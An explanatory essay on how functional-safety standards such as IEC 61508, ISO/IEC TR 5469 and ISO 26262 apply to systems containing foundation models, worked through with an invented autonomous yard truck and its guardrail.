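# Certifying the safety of systems that contain a foundation model

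## What functional-safety certification assumes

Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on electrical, electronic and software systems working correctly. A controller that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank climbs too high provides functional safety, whereas the tank's thick steel protects people in a way that doesn't depend on such systems. The general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The current edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), has seven parts. Several industries have their own versions, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 62061 for machinery. Certifying a system means confirming, from evidence, that it meets the applicable standard.

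IEC 61508, the functional-safety standard, grew out of an argument about software. Before the 1980s, engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays, and many of them distrusted the programmable controllers that followed, according to *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Software was harder to understand than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until a particular condition triggered them, a small change could introduce new faults, and there was no agreed way to develop it. The standard's first edition, published in 1998, allowed software in safety systems on the condition that its developers followed a disciplined process.

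People now raise much the same objections to foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Some turn images and text into physical actions, and *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes their use in robots, calling them vision-language-action models. The 1998 answer does not easily carry over to foundation models, because much of functional safety consists of taking a system apart and checking the pieces.

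### An invented yard truck

Suppose a freight company wants to automate a yard truck, the short tractor that moves trailers between parking bays and loading docks. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A foundation model receives camera images and a job in plain words, such as "take the trailer to dock 6", and proposes a path ten times a second. A separate component, the guardrail, checks each path against written rules, using its own computer and its own lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). If the guardrail rejects a path, it brakes the truck to a stop. This simple backup action is called the fallback.

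One version of the truck never leaves a closed site where only trained staff walk. The other also drives on public roads between two depots.

The hazard is that the truck strikes a person. The target is fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). Nobody could test the model alone to that standard, because ten million hours is about 1,140 years of continuous driving, during which the model would make 360 billion proposals. The guardrail is appealing because engineers might be able to certify it under the established rules and leave the model out of the safety calculation. Whether this works depends largely on what those rules assume. It may only shift the doubt from the model to the lidar's ability to detect a person in heavy rain.

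### Hazards, safe states and two kinds of failure

IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in safety-related systems, gives the same definitions. Strictly, the source of harm in the yard is the truck's moving mass and the collision is a "hazardous event", but engineers commonly name a hazard after its event, as in "striking a person".

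A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. For the truck, one safety function would be to brake to a standstill whenever a person is within stopping distance of its path. On the closed site, the safe state is stationary with the brakes on. On a public road, stopping can be very dangerous in some places, such as a level crossing, so the road version may need a fallback that steers the truck somewhere safe before stopping.

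Hardware fails at random. Nobody can predict when a particular lidar's laser will burn out, but across thousands of lidars these failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can measure and use in a formula.

A systematic failure is caused by a fault in design or process, so it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If a programmer calculated the guardrail's stopping distance for dry asphalt, every truck in the fleet will brake too late on ice. Replacing the computer does not remove the fault; only changing the design or process does. Software, including a foundation model, does not wear out, so all failures that originate in it are systematic.

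Engineers also separate dangerous failures from safe ones, and the truck's target counts only the dangerous ones. If the lidar fails and the truck keeps driving without being able to detect obstacles, the failure is dangerous. A false alarm that stops the truck in an empty yard is safe, though a nuisance.

### The V-shaped development process

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into sixteen phases, from concept to decommissioning. Engineers first identify the hazards, compare the risk with the tolerable level, and decide how much of the required risk reduction each safety function must provide. They record the result in a safety requirements specification, which they must keep up to date for as long as the system exists.

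For software, the work follows a V-shaped sequence. Engineers start down the left side by writing the software's safety requirements, choosing an architecture, dividing it into modules and designing each module. They write the code at the bottom. They then work up the right side, testing the modules individually, then joined together, then as a whole system, and finally validating the result against the requirements at the top. At each stage on the right, they test against a document from the left.

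Lundteigen follows one requirement, that the software shall trip a reactor on high pressure, down the left side. At the architecture level, this becomes a pressure reading through a safety input module, shutdown logic in a particular controller and a command to a valve. At the lowest level, it specifies a single sensor and the rack, card and channel it plugs into. An inspector can then find out why that channel exists, even ten years later, by tracing it back to the original requirement.

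ISO 26262 also calls for safety requirements, unit verification and integration testing at the level of the software component, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). But the layers of a neural network don't correspond to requirements, so there is nothing to specify on the lower left side of the V-model. This problem is more serious than the one raised in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026), which faults the V-model for giving machine learning too little flexibility.

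### Integrity levels, and why software gets no measured rate

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for the rigour required of a safety function, not of a device or a whole vehicle. For a function that works continuously or is needed at least once a year on average, each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour. Functions needed less often are graded by their probability of failing when needed. The last column below shows how long a tester would have to run the system without failure to be 95% confident that it meets the highest failure rate allowed in each band.

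| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours | 3 million hours (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion hours | 300 million hours (34,000 years) |

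The truck's target puts its braking function at SIL 3. Under IEC's rules, nobody may claim a rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour for a single safety-related system of this kind, however good the design. ISO 26262 has a similar scale for cars, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D. Engineers assign a level by rating how severe a hazardous event would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it.

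The testing times come from a calculation that *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508* (Ladkin, 2010) applies to software. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than λ, a tester must run the system without failure until that chance falls to 0.05, which takes T = ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ hours. For 99% confidence, it takes about 4.6/λ hours.

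A fleet of 1,000 yard trucks driving day and night could collect 30 million hours in about three and a half years. They would have to do it without one failure, in conditions that match later use, and without changing the software, since an upgrade can make the earlier hours worthless as evidence. Ladkin adds that whether a software failure is dangerous depends on the surrounding system, so a tester who looks at the software alone has to count every failure, even the harmless ones.

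IEC 61508 grades software by the process that produced it. The 2010 edition acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, and it permits a maker to treat the numerical target as met after satisfying all the standard's requirements. The draft third edition (IEC, 2025) keeps this rule. For software, the requirements are largely techniques, and higher safety integrity levels (SILs) call for more of them or stricter use of them. For instance, the tables highly recommend, at all four levels, a programming language that lets developers avoid pointers, recursion and other features that are hard to verify. They highly recommend computer-aided checking of error-prone parts of the language only from SIL 3 upward. A maker who omits a highly recommended technique has to explain why.

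The listed techniques may not be a good substitute for measurement. Ladkin found no demonstrated connection between them and the failure rate of the resulting software, and called the situation disastrous. He acknowledged that some firms could show results. Praxis, a British company, had delivered code with up to a hundred times fewer errors than the one to three per thousand lines then typical of safety-critical software. But such a record reflects a company's culture and long-serving staff as well as its methods.

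The criticism matters for foundation models because it lowers the standard they have to meet. Assessors accept conventional software at SIL 3 without a measured failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Experts have agreed to accept a series of documented steps, which an outsider can inspect, in place of that measurement. Foundation models also lack a measured rate, and so far they have few such steps.

### What "decomposable" means

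The steps work only on a decomposable system. Engineers must be able to split such a system into parts, specify and verify each part, show that each is independent of the others, and then recombine the parts in an argument about the whole system. Decomposability involves four assumptions, and a system can satisfy some but not others.

Each part needs a complete specification, a statement of what it must do in every condition it will meet. For example, a tester can check a rule that the guardrail must brake if any lidar return lies within a metre of the proposed path. Completeness is hard to define even for ordinary software. Ladkin asked only for "relative" completeness and admitted that experts disagreed about what that meant. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the lack of complete formal specifications as a persistent bottleneck for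 systems with learned components. The model itself has no such specification, because its developers chose training data instead of writing one. No document sets out, for instance, what a crouching worker looks like from a cab at dusk.

The second assumption is traceability, an unbroken chain from each hazard to the part that controls it and back again. According to IEC's (2026) summary of changes, the software part of the coming edition requires traceability across the whole software life cycle instead of setting it out within individual phases. An assessor can trace the guardrail's one-metre rule to a few lines of code, but can't do the same for whatever the model has learned about people, which is spread over millions of examples and then over its weights. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), a paper on networks that turn camera pixels directly into steering, notes that ISO 26262 allocates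 requirements to components whose failure modes engineers can list. A network that does everything from pixels to steering is a single component, and no one can list its failure modes.

Engineers must also show freedom from interference, meaning that a fault or change in one part does not disturb another. The draft software part from IEC (2025) has an annex on separating software elements that share a computer, both in space and in time. For example, a crashed path planner must be unable to overwrite the guardrail's memory or use up its processor time. Developers of conventional software also design each risk-reducing measure so that they can test it alone. Measures applied by training a model cannot be isolated this way. If developers add pictures of crouching workers to reduce one risk and retrain the model, it may get worse at handling cyclists, and they will find out only by testing everything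 again. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes this effect under the heading of non-separability.

Although parts of the model can interfere with one another, engineers can still isolate the whole model from the system's other components by ordinary means, such as running it on its own computer with its own power supply. Much of the case for a guardrail depends on this isolation.

Finally, certification assumes there is a rule for combining the parts' failure rates. IEC (2010) gives methods for hardware in Part 6 of the standard. Where every part in a chain must work, the rates add. If the guardrail's lidar fails dangerously 4×10⁻⁸ times an hour, its computer 2×10⁻⁸ and the brakes 3×10⁻⁸, the chain's rate is 9×10⁻⁸ an hour, just inside the truck's target.

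Duplicate parts do much better, provided they fail independently. Take two lidars, either of which is enough. Each fails dangerously and unnoticed at a rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics test both every T = 1,000 hours. Let β be the share of failures that strike both together from a single cause, such as a bad batch or a flooded housing, and set it at 5%. The pair then fails at roughly

((1 − β)λ)² T + βλ ≈ 0.1×10⁻⁸ + 5×10⁻⁸ per hour.

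The second lidar would have cut the failure rate a thousandfold if the two lidars failed independently. Because 5% of failures have a common cause that disables both, it cuts the rate only about twentyfold, and these common-cause failures make up nearly all of the remaining risk.

Assessors also use a shortcut for hardware. A channel takes the level of its weakest device, and parallel channels together take the level of the best one plus the number of hardware failures the arrangement can tolerate. In Lundteigen's example, parallel channels at SIL 1, SIL 1 and SIL 2 together reach SIL 4. Redundancy raises the level a lot here, but it would add little safety if all three channels ran the same faulty program. ISO 26262 has a related rule, ASIL decomposition, which lets two sufficiently independent elements share a requirement, each at a lower level.

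The model has no steady error rate to enter into any of these calculations, because its errors cluster by condition. It might drive without fault through 10,000 hours of dry daylight and then misjudge many frames in a row on one wet evening. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning a shortfall in specification or performance rather than a broken part. A rate measured in one yard may not hold in another, and if fog degrades the cameras and the guardrail's lidar together, multiplying their separate error rates will understate the chance that both miss the same person.

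### Who certifies

Certification is done by independent certification bodies, not by the organizations that write the standards. IEC disclaims the role in its foreword. The best-known certifiers are exida and the German companies that share the name TÜV, which examine products and issue what the industry calls SIL certificates. A manufacturer might obtain one for a lidar or a safety controller, and the builder of the truck would then buy certified parts and be responsible for how they work together.

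Assessors also review whole projects. In the process industry, according to Lundteigen, one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site, where they spot-check the main documents and question the engineers. One such assessment is mandatory before start-up, and others follow perhaps every five years. The review can be this brief only because the maker has already divided the evidence into pieces that an outsider can sample. The draft third edition adds minimum levels of independence for verifiers and assessors. It also notes that a maker can show conformity through a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

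A certificate is rarely the same as permission to operate. In some sectors an authority must approve the product first, and in others the maker declares compliance and is held responsible for it afterwards. For road vehicles, the system depends on the country. European authorities approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, while manufacturers in the United States certify their own. The road-going yard truck would follow the system of the country where it is used. The closed-site version would fall mainly under rules for machinery and workplaces.

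The standard is about to change. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition as not permitting artificial intelligence in safety systems at all. The draft third edition covers some classes of AI technology, partly by reference to a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists publication as expected in early 2027. Until then, anyone assessing the yard truck has to work from the 2010 edition.

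## Classifying the model's role under IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 deals with AI mainly in the fifth row of Part 3's Table A.2, which grades techniques for software architecture. The row is titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and lists it as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upward. A developer may still use it at those levels after setting out the reasons in the safety plan and getting the assessor's agreement.

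Engineers disagree about what the row covers. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) takes it as advice against AI in general at SIL 2 and above, as does *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) stays closer to the wording and treats the row as advice against using AI to correct faults, because such software reconfigures itself while the system runs. A path-planning model with fixed weights neither corrects faults nor reconfigures itself, so on this reading the row wouldn't apply to the yard truck.

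The narrower reading fits the words better, but it does little to help certify the truck, because software that the row doesn't cover must still have the properties that the standard expects of any safety software. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists those that AI may compromise, including correctness against the specification, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a design that people can verify and test. A foundation model has trouble with all of these under either reading. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, the standards also rule out a software design with an explicit probability of failing its safety requirements. The software rules therefore make no provision for a supplier's promise that a model will detect 99.99% of pedestrians.

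Part 7 of the same edition is more favorable to AI. Its overview of techniques describes AI as able to support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way in diverse channels of a system", which the Analog Devices engineer quoted as a hopeful sign. Standards derived from IEC 61508 still mostly discourage AI, though. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* describes the rail standard EN 50128 and the machinery standard IEC 62061 as equally rigid, and the machinery rules matter most for the closed-site truck. The row in IEC 61508 may itself be dropped, since the entry is under review for future editions, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report on AI in safety-related systems.

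### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 replaces the single row with a grid. One axis is the usage level, which depends on how the AI relates to the safety function. The other is the technology class, which depends on how far known methods can be used to develop and check the AI. The grid is only an example in the report, and a technical report imposes no requirements, but the draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes. The truck examples below do not come from TR 5469.

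| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the yard truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make the system's decisions automatically | The model decides when to brake for a person |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make those decisions automatically | A network checks the lidar window for dirt and reports it |
| B1 | Used only during development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts the guardrail's braking code |
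| B2 | Used only during development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model drafts the code for the dirt check |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The model's driving changes how often the guardrail has to brake |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" | A model summarises yard traffic on an office server |

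Class I covers technology that engineers can develop and review under existing functional-safety standards. Class II covers technology that only partly fits those standards, but for which engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction. Class III covers technology that does not fit those standards and for which no known extra methods achieve that reduction.

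The Bureau of Indian Standards text combines the two axes as follows.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, B1, B2 and C | Existing functional-safety concepts apply | Existing concepts apply, together with an appropriate set of additional requirements | No known properties and methods reduce the risk enough |
| D | Existing functional-safety concepts apply | Existing functional-safety concepts apply | Existing functional-safety concepts apply |

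The five upper levels differ less than their names suggest, because the same three outcomes apply to all of them. In practice, the "appropriate set" for a Class II component will vary with the level. A diagnostic at Level A2 needs more scrutiny if safety depends heavily on it than if it is one of many.

The table also assumes that all learning at Levels A1 to C takes place during development. A model may keep learning in service only at Level D. A yard truck whose model adjusted its own weights after every shift would therefore fit the scheme only if it qualified for Level D.

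### The truck with and without a guardrail

Without a guardrail, the truck's model has to detect the person and trigger the brakes. It performs the safety function itself, which puts it at Level A1. If it is also Class III, the scheme offers no known route to certification. If it is Class II, the maker can proceed, but has to assemble the additional requirements and justify them.

TR 5469 suggests that a model belongs in Level C, not Level D, even when a guardrail takes over its safety function. Its example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often that system has to act. The yard truck's model adds to the demand on the guardrail every time it proposes a path that the guardrail must reject.

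The demand rate matters because the guardrail is imperfect. If the model proposes a path that would hit someone *d* times an hour, and the guardrail fails to stop such a path with probability *p*, collisions happen about *d* × *p* times an hour. If the guardrail misses one dangerous path in a thousand, the truck meets its target of 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour only while the model proposes fewer than one such path every 10,000 hours. A model might propose one every 20,000 hours in dry weather and one every 100 hours in heavy rain. The collision rate would then be 5×10⁻⁸ per hour in dry weather and 10⁻⁵ in heavy rain, a hundred times the target, even if the guardrail performed equally well in both.

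Engineers can remove *d* from the calculation by assuming the worst case, in which somebody is always in the way and the model always drives at them. Collisions then cannot be more frequent than guardrail breakdowns, and engineers can calculate the breakdown rate from the lidar, computer and brakes alone. But this limit covers only breakdowns. A lidar that is working properly may still return too few points from a crouching worker, and the guardrail could then miss someone each time the model chooses a dangerous path. The collision rate therefore still depends on the model's behaviour.

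A Class III model has no known route to certification at Level C, but at Level D the maker can apply the existing standards without having to show that the model is reliable. TR 5469 doesn't define how much segregation and behaviour control is "sufficient" for Level D, so the maker and the assessor have to work that out.

Segregation is the easier half. TR 5469 mentions a sandbox or a hypervisor, which are software barriers between programs. The truck's guardrail has more separation than that, with its own computer and lidar. The guardrail still has to read the model's proposed paths, so its developers must also show that a malformed path cannot crash it.

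Behaviour control requires more of the guardrail, because the model's actions also determine the situations in which the guardrail has to act. Suppose the model drives past the end of a parked trailer at 25 km/h and a worker steps out three metres ahead. Even with no delay and firm braking at 5 m/s², the truck needs almost five metres to stop. A guardrail that only checks for visible people would brake correctly, but the truck would still hit the worker. To support a claim of Level D, the guardrail would also have to limit the truck's speed near blind corners and prevent every other situation the model could create in which the guardrail would act too late.

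A learned guardrail would not solve the problem. If the guardrail used the foundation model or its own neural network to determine whether an obstacle was a person, that AI would be part of the safety function and would again be classified at Level A1.

### A disputed Level D in hydrogen refuelling

Published classifications can be generous. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an aid for operators who refuel ships with compressed hydrogen. One AI model estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings, and another forecasts how the gas will spread, with a confidence range. On test data, the forecast concentrations were off by about 0.018 on average, not far from the sensors' precision of 0.01. A separate emergency shutdown system, running on a conventional logic controller, closes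 the valves when the hydrogen reaches the lowest concentration that can burn.

Flehmig and colleagues place the AI at Level D. They reason that the shutdown system works independently, so a fault in the AI or its monitoring might cause an unnecessary intervention but cannot stop the valves from closing. The AI and the shutdown system share inputs in this design, so a bad sensor could cause errors in both, but the shutdown system would have that weakness even without the AI.

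The classification is still open to challenge. The forecasts are meant to let operators act early and avoid an emergency shutdown, which changes how often the shutdown system has to work. This closely resembles TR 5469's example of Level C. A falsely reassuring forecast could lead operators to wait, and the shutdown system would then face a demand they might otherwise have prevented.

The argument for Level D is that the forecast affects the plant only through a human's actions, and the shutdown function itself is unchanged. TR 5469 also leaves room for Level D, since it puts systems that help a human supervisor foresee the outcome of a decision at "Usage Level C or D". The argument is weaker for the yard truck than for the refuelling aid, because no operator reviews the truck model's proposals and each path goes to the steering and brakes unless the guardrail rejects it.

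### The model as an offline design tool

The freight company could also leave the model out of the truck and use it in the office, for example to draft the guardrail's braking code. This use is at Level B1, because the finished function will determine automatically when to brake. Read literally, the table gives a Class III model no route at this level either. This seems too strict, because engineers can read and test the drafted code as they would a colleague's.

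TR 5469 contains an argument for relaxing the classification. Engineers sometimes analyse and verify what a learning algorithm has found, then turn it into ordinary engineering knowledge. The Bureau of Indian Standards text allows models built on such knowledge to count as Class I. For example, if a foundation model suggested a braking margin of 1.2 metres, an engineer could independently derive the margin from the truck's speed, load and brakes, and base the guardrail on that derivation instead of the model's suggestion.

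Part 3 of the draft third edition adds a mandatory annex on confidence in offline support tools, including how to classify a tool by its use. Part 4 of the draft defines "direct verification" as checking a tool's output without depending on any other software tool. A careful human review of a few hundred lines of braking code would fit that definition.

Review works less well when the danger comes from something the tool leaves out. If the company asks the model for a list of test scenarios and the list contains no worker kneeling behind a wheel, a reviewer sees only plausible scenarios. To find the omission, the engineers would need to compare the list with their own hazard analysis, so the model would add to their work instead of replacing it.

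### Is a foundation model Class II or Class III?

TR 5469 describes deep learning models as "more likely" to belong to Class II or Class III than to Class I, but it does not assign foundation models to a specific class.

The case for Class II starts by separating the model from the conventional software around it. TR 5469 lets each component of a product that contains a neural network have its own class. The numerical libraries and machine code that run the network are conventional software, which engineers can review under IEC 61508 as Class I. An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards text reviews the technique tables of the 2010 edition row by row and finds most of the techniques usable for AI elements too, including black-box testing, impact analysis and configuration management. The main gaps concern the trained model. Coding standards suit the libraries but are very difficult to apply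 to a model, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system.

For the part that remains, TR 5469 lists methods such as measuring how well the data covers the operating conditions, analysing how the training process could fail, and adding supervision. Some requirements stay the same whatever technology meets them. For example, existing standards for person-detecting sensors require a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a stated tolerance, and a tester can apply that requirement to a learned detector too. Opacity alone does not put a model in Class III, since TR 5469 gives Class II technology as its example of AI that is not yet fully explainable.

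TR 5469, published in 2024, describes Class III as lacking known methods "at the time of publication". A new verification method could also move a technology from Class III to Class II without any change to the technology.

The argument for Class III is based on the trained weights. According to TR 5469, the parameters of complex models such as neural networks are often too complicated for people to understand, analyse and verify. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 are not enough on their own, because the design of a machine-learning model fixes "only how it learns, but not what it will learn". This is a good argument against Class I, but it doesn't rule out Class II, because the existing standards also fall short for Class II by definition.

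Applying TR 5469's method for Class II technology raises a more serious difficulty, which is specific to foundation models. The method divides the making of an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, drawing knowledge from it, and processing new inputs into outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, find methods that support them and set acceptance criteria. The truck's builder controls the processing and perhaps some fine-tuning, but another company gathered most of the data and did most of the training, probably without yard trucks in mind. If that company doesn't disclose the data, the builder can hardly set acceptance criteria for it. A small network trained from scratch on images of the yard would avoid this difficulty.

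The model's class should probably depend on how much risk reduction the function needs. Class II requires methods that achieve "the necessary risk reduction", and a SIL 3 function needs far more than a SIL 1 function. The same model could therefore be Class II in one function and Class III in another that needs more risk reduction. This follows from the definition in TR 5469, although TR 5469 does not state it. On this reading, a foundation model that is the only thing keeping the truck from hitting people belongs in Class III for now, because no published standard contains methods that would support a SIL 3 claim for it. A maker who disagrees should be able to name such methods and show that they are sufficient.

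In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, wrote that if he had to defend using AI in safety now, people would ask why he had taken the risk. He expected that one day he might instead have to explain why he had *not* used AI that could have prevented an accident. He added that some people think this moment has already come, perhaps for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's.

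### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC had still not published the third edition of IEC 61508 by early December 2026. Part 1 was at IEC stage 50.60, after the vote on the final draft and before publication.

Part 1 will contain little about AI itself. IEC's list of changes describes a clarification of scope, called "software technology class", with further references to external guidance. The British Standards Institution released the 2025 draft for comment as *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*. The draft applies to Class I algorithms, and to Class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, but not to Class III.

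A note in the same draft allows safety integrity levels to apply to the hardware that runs an algorithm of any class. The maker of the yard truck could therefore buy a computer with a SIL 3 certificate and run a Class III model on it. Buyers could easily miss that the certificate covers failures of the computer, not whether the model recognises a person.

The draft scope of Part 3, which covers software, is unclear. The relevant line in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* applies the document to Class I, then names Classes II and III after a semicolon, without a verb. The committee may have meant to include all three classes, or may have dropped the words that exclude or restrict the last two. The draft of Part 1 makes a restriction the more likely reading.

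The cross-references do not match either. For the class definitions, the draft of Part 1 cites clauses 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 of Part 4, while the draft of Part 3 cites clauses 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the IEC draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines direct verification for software tools. Until IEC publishes the final Part 3, makers should not rely on the draft to bring a Class III model within the standard.

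### ISO/IEC TS 22440

The route for Class II depends on TS 22440, which is also unpublished. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, it is being written by a joint working group of AI specialists from one committee and functional-safety specialists from another. The original justification, in BSI's *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, was that general functional-safety standards did not comprehensively cover safety-critical AI, which made such AI hard for industries to adopt. The project began as a single document, but on 6 May 2024 ISO/IEC closed it and registered three parts.

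Part 1 contains the requirements, Part 2 the guidance and Part 3 examples of application. All three cover AI inside a safety function (the truck without a guardrail), conventional safety functions that protect a system controlled by AI (the truck with one), and AI that helps to design, develop or verify safety functions (the model as a design tool). *Artificial intelligence*, the project notice for Part 1 from the German standards body DIN, describes the document as one to use alongside the applicable functional-safety standards, so it will not replace IEC 61508. According to BSI, Part 2 will discuss security threats and give specific details on machine learning.

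The most recent official date is for Part 3, which ISO/IEC list as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The public listings for Parts 1 and 2 show only their registration in 2024, although work has continued. The safety consultancy Reynolds & Moore announced a June 2026 webinar on the draft's recent changes and the future direction of Part 1. The firm also scheduled a two-day course for October, which MassRobotics' notice, *Understanding ISO/IEC TS 22440*, advertises as training on the "latest draft". Flehmig and colleagues, also writing in October, still described TS 22440 as a standard under development.

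The working group may ask AI developers for more discipline than many are used to. Before its meeting in Sydney in October 2025, Kindermann complained of people who feed data into a system and cheer when it behaves nicely. He wanted them to manage requirements and configurations and give solid proof that their concept is valid, and he said the group's work was heading that way.

If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 is ready, makers of Class II systems would not yet have access to the additional requirements the standard calls for. In the meantime, they would have to use TR 5469 and agree the missing requirements with their assessor case by case.

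## Allocating integrity requirements under ISO 26262

The road-going version of the yard truck comes under ISO 26262, which has covered trucks as well as cars since its second edition in 2018. The standard has no equivalent of the usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469. Engineers rate each hazard, write a top-level requirement to address it, and pass that requirement and its integrity level down to parts of the vehicle. A foundation model therefore gets its level from what the truck relies on it to do.

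### Rating the truck's hazards

Work starts with the "item", the system or group of systems that provides a function of the whole vehicle. On the truck, the item is automated driving, including the model, the guardrail, their sensors and the connections to the steering and brakes. Engineers combine each way the item could malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales:

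- Severity runs from S0 (no injury) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injury).
- Exposure runs from E0 to E4, with E4 for situations that take up more than a tenth of operating time.
- Controllability runs from C0 to C3. At C3, fewer than nine in ten of the people involved could act in time to avoid the harm.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) reproduces the table that converts these ratings into a level. Adding the three digits gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is QM ("quality management"), for which ordinary quality processes are enough. The truck and the ratings below are invented.

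| Hazardous event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At 50 km/h on the road, the truck fails to brake for a person crossing | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| On the road, the truck brakes hard for nothing with traffic close behind | S2 | E4 | C3 | ASIL C |
| At walking pace on the closed site, the truck fails to brake for a trained worker | S3 | E3 | C1 | ASIL A |

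The freight company's target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour does not affect these levels. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), the ISO 26262 table has the same acceptable risk built in for every hazard, however many hazards a vehicle has. Users of IEC 61508 can set a different acceptable risk.

Controllability is hard to rate for a truck with nobody in the cab. Only people outside the truck can act to avoid a collision, and a pedestrian has little chance of dodging a truck at 50 km/h. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls controllability potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles in general.

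Companies rarely publish these analyses. Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues published a complete one in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017), for a driverless truck that shields roadworks on German motorway hard shoulders at up to 12 km/h. They rated severity and controllability entirely by expert judgement. They rated obstacle detection, including detection of people, as QM because people could generally get out of the way of such a slow truck.

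In one of their scenarios, a person stands between the truck and a stopped vehicle. The experts chose S2, E2 and C1, which add up to 5, or QM. Raising the severity to S3, which seems wise for someone caught between two vehicles, still gives QM. But if the person is kneeling with their back to the truck, C3 is more realistic, and the total rises to 8, or ASIL B. A guess about whether people will step aside can therefore determine whether a learned detector faces any safety requirement.

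*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) is the closest published match to the yard truck. It covers driverless delivery vans steered by sensors and computers in the depot. Below 10 mph and with pedestrian access restricted, five of the six safety goals needed only QM, and the sixth, limiting the van's speed, needed ASIL A. Speed limiting, the depot's obstacle detection and the emergency stop all rose to ASIL C at 10 to 25 mph with people free to walk anywhere. Pandey and colleagues recommend starting with slow operation in a controlled area, which the yard truck's owner could do on the closed site but not on public roads.

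The depot analysis contains two mistakes that an assessor should catch. It rates the van's obstacle detection at only ASIL B, on the grounds that automatic emergency braking gives some control, but that braking depends on the same detection. Under Part 3 of ISO 26262, engineers rate an item without its own safety mechanisms to prevent this circularity. The analysis also lets a van drive on for three seconds after losing contact with the depot, on the assumption that it covers 10 metres in that time at 15 mph. The van would cover 20 metres, twice the range of its sensors.

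The rule against circularity applies to the yard truck too. Its builder cannot use the guardrail to justify rating the hazard below ASIL D. The guardrail is considered later, as a way to meet the ASIL D requirement.

### From safety goals to components

For each event rated above QM, engineers write a safety goal. The truck's main goal might be "the truck shall not strike a person in its path", at ASIL D. They then derive requirements for detecting the person, deciding to brake and applying the brakes, and each requirement inherits ASIL D. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest level among them, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains. If the model alone detects people and decides when to brake, it is an ASIL D component.

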